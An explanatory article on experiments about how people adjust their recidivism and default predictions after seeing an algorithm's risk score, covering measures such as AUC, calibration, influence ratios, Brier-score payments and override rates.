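# How people revise their own predictions when shown an algorithm's risk estimate

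## What is a risk estimate, and how well do people predict without one?

A risk estimate is a figure for how likely a person is to do something, or to come to harm, within a set time. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime or miss a hearing. Lenders want to know whether an applicant will default, and child welfare agencies whether a child named in a call to their hotline is in danger. Many of them now use a risk assessment instrument, a statistical tool that turns recorded facts about a person into a score. Staff may see the score as a probability, a band such as "medium", or a yes/no prediction, and they then make the final judgement. Since about 2018, researchers have run experiments on this last step to find out whether people adopt, adjust or ignore the score, and whether their predictions improve.

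Much of this research concerns criminal justice, where a risk score can affect bail, parole and punishment. At sentencing, scores can influence the choice between prison and a community sentence, the length of the sentence, and conditions such as electronic tagging (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022, *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*).

### From a file to a score

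A hypothetical defendant is 33 and has been arrested for felony theft. He has three earlier offences as an adult and none as a juvenile. The most heavily used dataset in the field contains facts of this kind (age, sex, charge, and juvenile and adult record) for 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. It also contains each defendant's score from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial instrument.

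*Understanding risk with FOTRES?* says that defendants answer 137 questions after arrest, including whether a parent ever went to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. COMPAS then produces a number from 1 to 10, and labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The company that owns COMPAS, equivant, disputes part of this account in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, which maintains that the vast majority of the 137 items concern a defendant's needs and are not used to predict risk.

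Suppose the man gets a 4, at the top of the low band. The 4 is a decile, a rank within a reference group, so it does not mean a 40% chance. An instrument that reports probabilities might put his chance at 35%. A judge who reads the same file may focus on the three earlier offences and think 60% is more accurate.

Only the outcome can settle whose prediction was closer. The Broward data record whether a person was arrested again within two years, so accuracy in these studies means accuracy at predicting arrests. This is an imperfect measure, because arrest records miss crimes that police never discover and include arrests of people who did nothing.

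### How good is a score?

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the outcome occurs. Among 1,000 of the Broward defendants whom several studies have used, 48% were arrested again within two years, but only 11% were arrested for a violent crime. An accuracy figure means little without the base rate, because someone who answered "no" for every defendant would be right 52% of the time about any new arrest and 89% of the time about an arrest for a violent crime.

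Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual outcomes. If an instrument is well calibrated, about 35 of every 100 defendants to whom it gives a 35% chance of a new arrest will be arrested again, but the estimate doesn't identify which 35. Calibration alone is also easy to achieve. An instrument that gave all 1,000 Broward defendants a 48% chance of a new arrest would be perfectly calibrated but useless for distinguishing between them.

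The AUC (area under the curve) measures the second ability, ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a score at least as high as a randomly chosen non-reoffender's, or Pr(r(X₁) ≥ r(X₀)), where r is the predicted risk, X₁ is the reoffender and X₀ is the non-reoffender. Suppose two reoffenders have scores of 8 and 4, and three non-reoffenders have scores of 6, 5 and 2. The reoffender with the 8 outranks all three non-reoffenders, and the one with the 4 outranks only the non-reoffender with the 2, so four of the six possible pairs are ranked correctly and the AUC is 0.67. Coin-flipping gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

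An AUC of 0.67 is about what real instruments achieve. Fazel and colleagues reviewed validation studies of 11 instruments commonly used in sentencing. In the independent studies with more than 500 people, the AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. When they pooled the results by instrument, the best reached 0.73 and none of the others exceeded 0.66. They could hardly assess calibration, because only two of 36 studies reported it. Both studies tested the Static-99, an instrument for sexual offending, and in one of them it predicted nearly twice as many reoffenders as there were.

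At an AUC of 0.65 to 0.70, a non-reoffender has a higher score than a reoffender in about one in three comparisons. The public seems to expect better. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms* reports that people guess too low when estimating how often credit-scoring and recidivism algorithms err, and would accept even fewer errors than they estimate.

### Four terms for what people do next

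When the judge who would say 60% on her own sees the score of 35%, she may end up anywhere between the two. The share of the gap that she closes is called the score's influence. The literature has four other terms for possible explanations of her revision, which lead to different predictions.

*Anchoring* occurs when seeing a number first pulls a person's estimate towards it more than the information in the number justifies. If judges anchor, one who sees the 35% before opening the file should give a lower final estimate than one who forms her own view first, even though both have the same information by the end.

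*Automation bias* means following a wrong automated output despite contrary evidence, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. It shows up only where the output is wrong. Suppose an instrument estimates a risk of 35%, but the file shows that a clerk left two recent convictions out of its input. A judge with this bias still answers 35%.

*Algorithm aversion* means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, especially after seeing it err. In this example, a person with algorithm aversion would keep their prediction close to 60% after seeing the algorithm's estimate, and even closer if they had seen a defendant with a low score back in court last week.

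An *override* is a final answer that differs from the algorithm's. The term doesn't imply a particular motive or a mistake. A judge who corrects for the missing convictions overrides the score, and so does one who dislikes computers. Studies use different criteria for an override. Some count any departure from a yes/no prediction and others count only gaps of a certain size, so an override rate means very little without its criterion.

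The same final answer can fit several of these descriptions. A judge who first estimates 60% and then moves to 40% after seeing the instrument's estimate may have anchored, or she may have sensibly concluded that the instrument predicts better than she does. Which explanation is right depends partly on how good her first estimate was.

### How well people do unaided

The best-known measurement comes from Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*. They drew 1,000 defendants from the Broward data, split them into 20 sets of 50, and wrote a short profile of each person. They hired 400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker read one set of 50 profiles and predicted, yes or no, whether each person would commit another crime within two years. Any misdemeanour or felony counted, according to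 Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). After each answer, the worker learned whether it was right.

The workers were right 62.1% of the time on average. The commercial tool COMPAS was right 65.2% of the time on the same 1,000 defendants. The median workers in the 20 sets averaged 62.8%, which was lower than COMPAS by a barely statistically significant margin (P = 0.045). Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula with two features nearly matched COMPAS, and they concluded that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice.

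Part of that conclusion depends on combining many people's judgments. Twenty workers judged each defendant, and taking the majority's answer raised accuracy to 67%, slightly above COMPAS. But a courtroom usually has one judge. Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reanalyzed the same data and found that individual workers' accuracy ranged from 38% to 80%. A majority vote hides that spread because one worker's unusual answer has little effect on the result.

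If 20 people each had a 62% chance of being right on every case, and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 86% of the time. The workers' majority vote was right only 67% of the time because they made the same mistakes. In *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) calculated that on average 80% of the workers who judged a given defendant agreed with each other.

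Bansak's main complaint was about calibration. He treated the share of workers who answered "yes" as the crowd's probability and compared it with the output of two statistical models he fitted to the same facts. The crowd was overconfident, putting too many defendants near 0 or 100%, and the models' probabilities were closer to the real rates. The comparison is a little unfair to the workers, who weren't asked for a probability. If twenty people each think the probability is 60%, they will all answer "yes", making the vote share 100%. But bail and sentencing decisions often need a finer estimate than yes or no, and the original experiment could not show that people provide one.

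Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) corrected this in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and changed other parts of the design. Their 645 Mechanical Turk workers gave probabilities on a 30-point scale and earned a bonus based on the Brier score, a rule that rewards honest probabilities. The researchers suspected that the 2018 study had made people look more accurate than they usually are, because it gave them a handful of highly predictive facts, told them the right answer after each case, and used a group in which nearly half reoffended. So they randomly assigned workers to receive feedback or not, and ran the task on four datasets.

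On the original data the original result held. On the same defendants' violent arrests it fell apart:

| | Any new arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 48% | 11% |
| Answering "no" every time | 52% correct | 89% correct |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Lin and colleagues' own statistical model | 68% | 89% |
| Workers with feedback (last 10 of 50 cases) | 64% | 83% |
| Workers without feedback | 62% | 60% |

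The workers in the right-hand column knew the base rate because the instructions stated it repeatedly, but they still overestimated the risk. Psychologists call this base rate neglect. The most effective remedy is experience. Workers who repeatedly predicted violence and found out they were wrong began to predict it less. Judges seldom get this feedback, because they may never hear what happened to the people they released, and the people they detained had no chance to prove them wrong.

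The 60% figure depends on the cutoff Lin and colleagues used, which counted any probability above one half as a "yes". A worker who gave the defendants probabilities between 51% and 80% would score 11% even if she ranked them perfectly by risk. Much of the gap therefore reflects the overall level of people's estimates, which feedback can lower. Lin and colleagues expected judges' ranking to be harder to improve.

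Two of the four datasets included scores from another instrument, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), which covers things like work, drinking and the company a person keeps. Some workers saw only a few basic facts about each person, and others read a paragraph covering ten risk factors. The longer version hardly changed how well people ranked the cases by risk, whereas the statistical model ranked them better with it. In the dataset where 9% of people on probation went back to prison, the half that workers with the full paragraph rated riskiest contained 58% of those who went back, compared with 50% for a random half. The riskiest half contained 74% when ranked by the LSI-R and 80% when ranked by the fitted model. With only the basic facts, people did about as well as the instruments on this measure.

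Researchers from the 2018 study contested these results, as Scientific American reported at the time. The experiment probably overstates how well people predict, because every fact in the longer paragraphs was relevant to the prediction. A real case file also contains lawyers' arguments, victims' statements and much that does not help with prediction. But the participants were online workers, and their failure to use ten risk factors well does not prove that a probation officer would fail too.

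Evidence from outside Mechanical Turk points the same way, although for a long time it was weaker than commonly believed. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined the existing reviews and found that none had directly compared instruments with unstructured judgement, and that 89% of the underlying studies had a high risk of bias. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) then made that comparison in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, combining 31 studies and 45,673 risk judgements. The instruments predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than unstructured judgement did, and the advantage remained after correcting for study quality.

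A person who is less accurate than the score on average could still improve on it by being right where it is wrong. Tan and colleagues looked for this in the 2018 data. COMPAS and the crowd were both right on 49.0% of defendants and both wrong on 18.9%. COMPAS alone was right on 16.2%, and the crowd alone on 15.9%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 81%, compared with about 65% for either one. But the recorded facts gave almost no indication of which to believe. Both relied mainly on age and the number of prior offences, and both did well on easy cases, such as a man of 30 with eight priors or one of 40 with none. The invented defendant, with three priors, falls in the range where the crowd tended to answer "high" and COMPAS "low". For the defendants on whom the two disagreed, Tan and colleagues' best model using both scores and all the recorded facts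 reached an AUC of 0.60, and leaving COMPAS out lowered the AUC by 0.01.

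## How do the experiments work, and how is the score's influence measured?

To measure how a score changes a person's prediction, researchers need to know what the person would have predicted without it. They can show the score to some people, withhold it from others and compare the two groups, or they can ask the same person for a prediction before and after showing the score. Three experiments published between 2019 and 2021 show how each method works.

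### One group with the score, one without

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) used two separate groups. In June 2018 they hired workers on Mechanical Turk to predict what defendants would do if released before trial. Workers began with a tutorial on pretrial release and a multiple-choice test, and had to answer every question correctly before continuing. They then read short profiles of 25 defendants, which gave each defendant's age, race, gender, type of offence, earlier arrests and convictions, and whether the defendant had ever failed to appear in court. After each profile, they estimated the chance that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, choosing from 0% to 100% in steps of 10.

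After removing people who failed an attention check or needed more than three attempts at the test, Green and Chen had 554 workers. Of these, 250 saw only the profiles, and the other 304 saw the same profiles plus a sentence giving the score.

Green and Chen built the instrument themselves from the records of 47,141 felony defendants whom courts had released before trial. They left out defendants who stayed in jail because nobody knows what those people would have done if released. The instrument used every fact in the profile except race and gender. Its AUC was 0.67, which is typical of the instruments that courts use. Green and Chen rounded each score to the nearest 10% to match the workers' scale.

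This experiment compares predictions from workers who saw the score with predictions from workers who didn't, so it doesn't directly measure anyone revising a prediction. The two groups are comparable because workers were randomly assigned to them and both judged defendants from the same pool of 500. Each defendant received predictions from an average of 12 or 13 workers without the score and about 15 with it. If the average prediction for a defendant is 30% without the score and 48% with it, the score is the most likely reason for the difference, although some of it may be chance because so few workers judged each defendant.

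### Six versions of the screen

One extra sentence is only the simplest way to present a score. In March 2019, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, compared it with four others. They had 1,156 participants on the bail task and 732 on a similar task about loans, where the profile described an applicant's income, credit score and home ownership and the terms of the loan, and the question was how likely the applicant was to default. Each participant judged 40 cases from a pool of 300, in one of six conditions:

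| Condition | What the participant sees | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The profile only | 191 | 112 |
| RA Prediction | The profile and the score together | 200 | 124 |
| Default | The profile and the score, with the answer already set to the score | 195 | 129 |
| Update | The profile only; then, after an answer, the profile with the score and a second chance to answer | 186 | 131 |
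| Explanation | The profile and the score, with the facts that raised or lowered the score most | 174 | 123 |
| Feedback | The profile and the score; then, after the answer, what really happened | 210 | 113 |

The Update condition presents the case and the score in two steps. The RA (risk assessment) Prediction, Default, Explanation and Feedback conditions show them together. Default copies the policy of places that treat the score as the presumptive answer and require judges to justify overrides. Feedback stands in for training.

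Default and Update were also based on what workers had said in the earlier experiment. Of the 156 June 2018 workers who described how they had used the score, 79 said they had started from it and adjusted, and 58 said they had made up their own minds first and then taken it into account. All of them had seen the case and the score on one screen. People don't always know how they reached an answer, but if these descriptions are roughly right, some participants who see both at once still make their own prediction first, and the two presentations differ less in practice than in design.

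### Two answers from the same person

In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) designed their experiment to compare the two presentations. Each of the 531 Mechanical Turk workers judged 40 people sentenced by Pennsylvania's criminal courts. For each offender, workers first estimated the likelihood of a new arrest within three years of release, using a slider with 1% steps, and then made a yes/no prediction of the same event. The instructions gave the rearrest rate for all offenders as 42%.

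The first 14 cases were practice. Workers saw no score, and after each pair of answers the screen showed the outcome, in green if their yes/no prediction was right and in red if it was wrong. For the next 25 cases, the feedback stopped and the score appeared in one of two ways, again assigned at random. The 260 workers in the simultaneous group saw the profile and the score together and answered both questions once. The 271 in the two-step group first answered both questions from the profile alone, then saw the profile again with the score and a reminder of their answers, and answered both questions again. For the fortieth case, everyone saw the profile and the score together and answered once.

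Fogliato and colleagues call the simultaneous group the "anchoring" setting and the two-step group the "non-anchoring" setting. These names describe what the researchers thought might happen, so it is safer to identify the groups by what participants saw.

Some smaller details also affect how far one can trust the comparison. The slider started at random at either 0% or 100%, so its starting position could not push all the answers in one direction. Workers in the two-step group earned their bonus only on the revised predictions, but the researchers didn't tell them this, to encourage the same effort on every answer. Because of a software fault, 188 workers saw all the cases that the score got right before any that it got wrong, but the fault affected both groups about equally.

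A more serious gap is that neither this experiment nor Green and Chen's Update condition had a comparison group that answered twice without seeing a score. Some people would probably change their answer on a second look, so part of any revision may not be due to the score.

### Influence

All three studies measure the effect of the score on a prediction with the same ratio:

influence = (final prediction − unaided prediction) ÷ (score − unaided prediction)

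Suppose a participant thinks a defendant's risk is 30%, sees a score of 60% and settles on 48%. She has moved 18 of the 30 points between her estimate and the score, so the score's influence is 18 ÷ 30 = 0.6. Her final answer is also a weighted average, with a weight of 0.6 on the score and 0.4 on her own estimate: 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 30 = 48. An influence of 0 means that she ignored the score, 0.5 means that she split the difference, and 1 means that she adopted the score. The calculation is the same when the score is lower than her estimate. If she starts at 60%, sees 35% and ends at 45%, she has moved 15 of the 25 points, and the influence is again 0.6.

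The measure comes from psychology, where it is usually called the weight of advice. In a judge-advisor experiment, a participant called the "judge" (not necessarily a court judge) estimates a quantity, such as the distance between two cities, then hears an advisor's estimate and gives a final one. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* traces this set-up to Sniezek and Buckley (1995). Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, used it to infer how much weight people gave each opinion, and found that they tended to give more to their own than to the advisor's. Researchers later replaced the advisor with an algorithm. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), studies of this kind surged around 2020.

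A good value of the ratio is different for risk scores than for human advisors. If two people are equally well informed and make independent errors, averaging their estimates is the best policy, so an influence of 0.5 is sensible. In the risk experiments, the participant has almost no information that the instrument lacks, and the instrument is based on thousands of past outcomes. Fogliato and colleagues say they would not expect their participants to outperform the score, for this reason. A participant who wanted to be accurate would do well to have an influence close to 1 in most cases. A real judge who has information that the instrument lacks, such as two recent convictions missing from its input, might be right to have an influence of 0. The influence figure alone therefore can't show whether people are using a score badly.

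The ratio is also unreliable when the unaided prediction and the score are close. Suppose the prediction is 58% and the score is 60%. A final answer of 65% gives an influence of 7 ÷ 2 = 3.5, and a final answer of 55% gives −3 ÷ 2 = −1.5. The participant may only have been a little careless with the slider, but a few such values can greatly distort an average. If the prediction and the score are identical, the ratio is undefined because it would require dividing by zero.

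Researchers deal with this by leaving out small gaps. Green and Chen excluded 112 of their 500 defendants because the score was less than 5 percentage points from the control group's average. Fogliato and colleagues excluded every prediction where the gap was 5 points or less. This makes the averages more stable, but they then describe only cases in which people and the score disagreed. The ratio can't show whether a participant became more confident after seeing a score that matched her own view.

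Even when a participant's first prediction is far from the score, the score's influence can be below 0 or above 1. If she starts at 30%, sees a score of 60% and ends at 75%, she has moved past the score, and its influence is 45 ÷ 30 = 1.5. If she instead ends at 20%, she has moved away from the score, and its influence is −10 ÷ 30 = −0.33. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which estimates how often people accept an AI system's recommendations, sets negative values and values above 1 to zero, on the grounds that these people rejected the advice.

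Replacing negative influence values with zero can bias the average upward. Suppose a score has no effect, but random variation gives half the cases an influence of 0.2 and the other half −0.2. The average influence is 0, but replacing the negative values with zero raises it to 0.1, and the score then appears to have had an effect.

### Whose unaided prediction?

In a two-step design, the unaided prediction is the participant's own first answer. In an experiment with separate groups, the people who see the score never make an unaided prediction, so the researcher has to use predictions from the people who didn't see it. For each defendant in the June 2018 study, Green and Chen took the average prediction of the group that saw the score, subtracted the average of the group that didn't, and divided the result by the difference between the score and the second average.

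Using the average prediction of people who didn't see the score as everyone's starting point works well for measuring the score's influence on a group, but badly for measuring its influence on one person. Suppose people without the score give a man a 30% risk on average, and his score is 60%. A pessimistic worker who sees the score but ignores it answers 48%, her own estimate. Her influence is calculated as 0.6, as if the score had moved her up from 30%. An optimist who also ignores the score and answers 12% gets −0.6. Both figures should be zero. Over many such workers the errors cancel, so the group's average influence is correctly measured as zero.

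The two methods can also give different averages for the same behaviour. Suppose two people see a score of 60%. One moves from 10% to 20%, so her influence is 10 ÷ 50, or 0.2. The other moves from 50% to 60%, so his is 10 ÷ 10, or 1. Averaging their individual influences gives 0.6. As a group, their average prediction moves from 30% to 40%, which gives an influence of 10 ÷ 30, or about 0.33. The group figure is lower because it gives more weight to people who start far from the score, and here the person who started farther away was influenced less.

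Some of the difference between the best-known figures could come from how they were calculated. Green and Chen's average of 0.61 in June 2018 uses group averages, while Fogliato and colleagues' 0.37 uses each person's own first answer.

The same problem arises within the March 2019 study. To calculate influence, Green and Chen started from the participant's own first answer in the Update condition and from the Baseline group's average in all the others. They again excluded cases where this starting point was less than 5 points from the score, but the rule has different effects in the two calculations. In Update, the first answer and the score are both multiples of ten, so the rule excludes only cases where they are equal. The Baseline average does not have to be a multiple of ten. If it is 44% and the score is 50%, the case stays in, and a participant who answers 60%, one step above the score,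 gets an influence of 16 ÷ 6, or 2.7. One who answers 40% gets −0.7. A difference in influence between Update and another condition is therefore hard to interpret, because it may come from how participants behaved or from how influence was calculated.

A group average is also uncertain when it includes few people. If unaided predictions about one defendant typically vary by 20 points around their mean, an average of 12 or 13 of them could easily be off by 6 points, which is more than the 5-point gap that Green and Chen required.

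A person's own first answer avoids these problems, but it may not be unaided. Participants in the Update condition made their first predictions from the same screen as the Baseline group, but theirs were more accurate. Green and Chen think seeing the score on earlier cases had trained them. If so, a participant who has learned from ten scores that her estimates are too high will start the eleventh case with a lower one. The ratio measures only how much she then revises that estimate, so it leaves out what she learned from the earlier scores.

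### Deviation, agreement and switching

Other measures don't use the ratio. One is deviation, the final prediction minus the score. The participant who ended at 48% after seeing 60% has a deviation of −12 points. Researchers can calculate deviation in every design because it doesn't require an unaided prediction. Fogliato and colleagues used it to compare their two groups because the simultaneous group had made no unaided predictions from which to compute influence.

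The average deviation from the score can be calculated with or without the minus signs. If one person answers 20 points above the score and another 20 points below, the average is 0 with the signs and 20 without them. The signed average shows whether people tend to predict higher or lower risk than the score, and the unsigned average shows how far their predictions are from it. Neither shows how much people changed their predictions after seeing the score. Someone who moved from 30% to 60% and someone who thought 60% all along both have a deviation of 0 from a score of 60%.

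The agreement rate, or agreement fraction, is the share of final answers that match the algorithm's. This is simple to count for yes/no answers, but for probabilities it depends on the response scale. Green and Chen's participants matched the score whenever they chose the same 10% step, which is easier than selecting the exact percentage with a slider. If an override means any departure from the algorithm's answer, the override rate is 100% minus the agreement rate.

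People can also agree with an algorithm without relying on it. In Fogliato and colleagues' two-step group, 61.7% of the yes/no predictions participants made before seeing the score matched the instrument's. In a simultaneous design, one would therefore expect an agreement rate of about 62% even if people ignored the score. Participants saw only a percentage, and the researchers counted every score above 50% as a "yes" prediction by the instrument.

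The switch rate is the share of answers that people change after seeing the algorithm's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance on AI, points out that simultaneous designs can't measure it because they don't record a first answer. Published switch rates also use different denominators. If a participant and an algorithm disagree on 40 of 100 cases, and she changes her answer to match in 10 of them, she has switched in 10% of all cases but 25% of the cases where they disagreed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* defines the rate over all decisions, whereas *Beyond AI advice* counts only the cases where the two disagreed at first. Some studies count changes in any direction, and others count only those that end in a match with the algorithm.

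According to the review, eight studies used agreement and eight used switching, but neither measure shows whether people were right to follow the advice. To assess this, researchers usually measure over-reliance (agreeing with incorrect advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice).

These last two measures work better for advice that is plainly right or wrong, such as a diagnosis, than for risk scores. A score of 35% isn't wrong just because the defendant is arrested again. A researcher can count every score above 50% as a "yes" and then mark it right or wrong, but that treats 51% and 95% as the same prediction. The alternative is to use a measure that grades probabilities.

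### Paying for honest probabilities

The grade that all three experiments used is the Brier score. With the prediction written as a fraction and the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, it is

Brier score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The best possible Brier score here is 1 and the worst is 0. Many writers leave out the "1 −" in the formula, so that lower is better. In June 2018, Green and Chen paid workers $2 plus a bonus of up to $2, calculated as 8 cents times the Brier score for each of the 25 predictions. In March 2019, the rate was 5 cents for each of 40 predictions.

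The reason for paying in this way is that a participant earns most, on average, by reporting what she really believes. Suppose she thinks a defendant's risk is 30%:

| She reports | Score if it doesn't happen (70%) | Score if it happens (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 30% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

This holds for any belief. If she believes the risk is q and reports p, her average score is 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)². Her report affects only the last term, so her average score is highest when p equals q. The same incentive applies after she sees the algorithm's score, so if it changes her belief, she does best on average by reporting the new one.

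However, the financial incentive is weak. In June 2018, a worker who believed 30% and reported 50% gave up 0.04 of a point, or about a third of a cent. Doing so for all 25 defendants would have cost her 8 cents. Workers could also earn about the average payment of $1.54 with little or no effort. Answering 50% every time guaranteed $1.50, and answering 30% every time would have earned about $1.58, because about 30% of the defendants in the pool missed court or faced another arrest. Green and Chen explained the payment rule in the tutorial and tested people on it, so participants probably knew that honest answers earned the most, but they had little reason to think hard about the difference between 30% and 40%.

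Small differences in Brier scores can be meaningful because an uninformative answer of 50% already scores 0.75. A rise from 0.76 to 0.79, for example, increases the margin over that baseline from 0.01 to 0.04.

Fogliato and colleagues offered more, up to $5 on top of $1.50. Each of the 25 cases with a score was worth up to 20 cents. For 13 of them, which the computer picked at random, payment depended on the Brier score of the probability, and for the other 12 on whether the yes/no prediction was right. In the instructions' example, a worker answers 30% and "no" about someone. If that person is not arrested again, the worker earns 18 cents if the case counts for the probability and 20 cents if it counts for the yes/no answer. If the person is arrested again, the worker earns 10 cents for the probability or nothing for the yes/no answer.

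### Why a probability doesn't give a yes/no answer

When workers are rewarded for correct yes/no predictions, they earn the most by answering "yes" if they think the risk is above 50% and "no" if they think it is below. A worker who believes the risk is 30% expects to be right 70% of the time by answering "no", but only 30% of the time by answering "yes". If people followed this policy, researchers could ask only for probabilities and work out the yes/no answers from them.

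Fogliato and colleagues asked for both a probability estimate and a yes-or-no prediction, and the two answers were often inconsistent. Participants predicted re-arrest in 26% of the cases they had rated below 50%, and no re-arrest in 9% of the cases they had rated above 50%. The share of "yes" answers rose with the estimate, from 44% for estimates of 40–49% to 76% at exactly 50% and 91% for estimates of 51–60%, but no single cutoff separated the "no" answers from the "yes" answers.

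Different cutoffs explain only part of this. About a third of participants (172 of 531) always answered as the 50% rule requires. Most of the rest had no fixed cutoff, so the same person might say "yes" to a man she rated at 35% and "no" to one she rated at 45%.

The researchers offer several explanations for the mismatch. Some participants may not have worked out that 50% was the profitable cutoff, since even well-educated people struggle with simple questions about probability. Some may have felt that missing a future offender was worse than wrongly suspecting someone, although both errors affected their pay equally. Carelessness probably contributed, because the mismatch was more common among the fastest answers. The researchers doubt that people misunderstood the slider. The split payment doesn't seem to be the cause either, because the pattern was almost the same in a pilot study whose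 50 participants received a flat $10 however well they predicted.

Deriving yes/no predictions from participants' probability estimates can misrepresent the kinds of error people make, even when it barely changes overall accuracy. When Fogliato and colleagues replaced participants' real yes/no predictions with derived ones, accuracy was 59.2%, compared with 57.6% for the real predictions, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the rate of false alarms, meaning re-arrest predicted for people who had none, was 40.8% for the derived predictions and 49.2% for the real ones. The rate of misses, meaning no re-arrest predicted for people who had one, was 40.4% for the derived predictions and 32.0% for the real ones. A researcher who had only the probabilities would have concluded that the two error rates were about equal, when participants' real predictions had a much higher rate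 of false alarms than of misses.

Lin and colleagues' results on unaided prediction depend on converting probabilities into yes-or-no predictions, and Fogliato and colleagues say that the usual assumption of a cutoff at one half fails in practice. If Lin's workers were also readier to say "yes" than their probabilities implied, asking them directly whether someone would commit a violent crime might have produced even more false alarms.

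How much people seem to rely on the score also depends on whether they give a probability or a yes/no answer. Suppose a participant first says 80% and "yes", sees a score of 55%, and revises to 65% and "yes". The score's influence on her probability is 15 ÷ 25 = 0.6, a large revision, but her yes/no answer hasn't changed. In the two-step group, participants moved their probabilities over a third of the way to the score on average but changed only 10% of their yes/no answers. They reported revising their probabilities 59% of the time and their yes/no answers 34% of the time.

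The format of the estimate probably matters too. Other experiments have shown participants a risk band or a yes/no prediction instead of a percentage. A band has no exact number to move towards, so a researcher has to choose a number to represent it before computing the influence. Fogliato and colleagues showed only a percentage, and they suspect that their participants would have switched to the instrument's yes/no answer more often if they had seen it.

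## How far do people move towards the score, and how often do they override it?

People usually end up between their own prediction and the score. In June 2018, Green and Chen measured an average influence of 0.61. In the 2021 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, the average influence in the two-step group was 0.37.

The difference between the two experiments looks smaller in percentage points, at least when the score was higher than the prediction. In Green and Chen's June 2018 experiment, scores above the control group's average prediction exceeded it by an average of 11 points, and seeing them raised predictions by about 7 points. Fogliato and colleagues' participants changed their estimates by an average of 6.7 points when they had started below the score. The experiments differed more when the score was lower than the prediction. Seeing the score lowered predictions by 14 points in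 Green and Chen's experiment, where the average gap was 25 points. Fogliato and colleagues' participants changed their estimates by 7.9 points, and their average gap was 21.6 points.

### Why one figure is 0.61 and the other 0.37

The two instruments were about equally good at ranking people by risk (AUCs of 0.67 and 0.70), so the quality of the advice probably explains little of the difference in results. The results were also calculated differently, one from group averages and the other from each person's own first answer, and this might explain more.

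Dividing the average revision in Fogliato and colleagues' study by the average gap gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The result is 7.9 ÷ 21.6, or 0.37, for estimates that started above the score, and 6.7 ÷ 14.1, or 0.48, for those that started below it. The study reported 0.33 and 0.45. The calculated figures are slightly too high because the average revision includes moves away from the score, yet even so they are only a little closer to 0.61 than the reported ones.

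Group averages can also distort the measured influence because they combine people who start on opposite sides of the score. Suppose the score is 50%. One person moves from 20% to 35%, an influence of 0.5, and another moves from 60% to 57%, an influence of 0.3. The average of their influences is 0.4, but their average prediction moves from 40% to 46%, which is 0.6 of the way to the score. If they had started at 40% and 80% with the same individual influences, the group figure would have been 0.2. This effect should make influence look larger for scores above the group's average than for scores below it, but Green and Chen found no significant difference, so it is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

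The remaining explanation, the two-step design, is unconvincing. Fogliato and colleagues also tested showing the case and the score together, and that group ended up further from the score than their two-step group did. The design should have had the opposite effect, because participants in the two-step group had already committed to an answer and could keep it without thought, while people who see the case and the score together have no earlier answer to defend.

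The response scale may also have affected how often people matched the score exactly. Green and Chen's scale had 10-point steps, so someone who thought 30% and saw 40% could only keep their estimate or adopt the score. Anyone inclined to move more than halfway would probably have adopted it. On Fogliato and colleagues' slider, the same person could have stopped at 36%.

Practice may also explain the difference. Fogliato and colleagues' participants had 14 practice cases before they saw any score, while Green and Chen's saw one with the first defendant. People who have already developed their own way of judging cases may be less willing to give it up. The two experiments also used different defendants, outcomes and payments, and nobody varied these features one at a time. It is safer to treat 0.37 and 0.61 as results for two particular set-ups than as estimates of a single true influence of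 risk scores.

### How often people give a different answer

Green and Chen's participants matched the rounded score in 40.8% of predictions, answered higher in 26.9% and answered lower in 32.3%. If any departure from the rounded score counts as an override, they overrode it in 59.2% of predictions. Some of the matching predictions would have been the same if participants had not seen the score.

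Participants went below the score more often than above it, but their predictions were 1.4 points higher than the score on average, so the upward overrides must have been larger on average. This may be partly because the instrument's predictions ran from 10% to 60%, which let participants go up to 90 points above a score but at most 60 points below one.

Participants were more likely to predict a higher risk than the score for younger defendants, for those arrested for a violent crime, and for those with more earlier arrests and convictions or a missed court date. The score already took all of these facts into account, so a participant who raised a 40% score to 50% because the man had once missed court was counting the missed date twice. Participants also moved less towards a low score when the defendant had missed court before.

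These participants mostly adjusted for facts the score already reflected, unlike a judge who corrects for convictions a clerk left out. They may not have realised that the score reflected these facts, or they may have thought it gave those facts too little weight.

People changed their minds much less often when they gave yes/no answers. Fogliato and colleagues' two-step group changed 10.2% of their yes/no predictions after seeing the score. They switched to match the instrument in 68.3% of these changes and switched away from it in the rest, so agreement with the instrument rose only from 61.7% to 65.4%.

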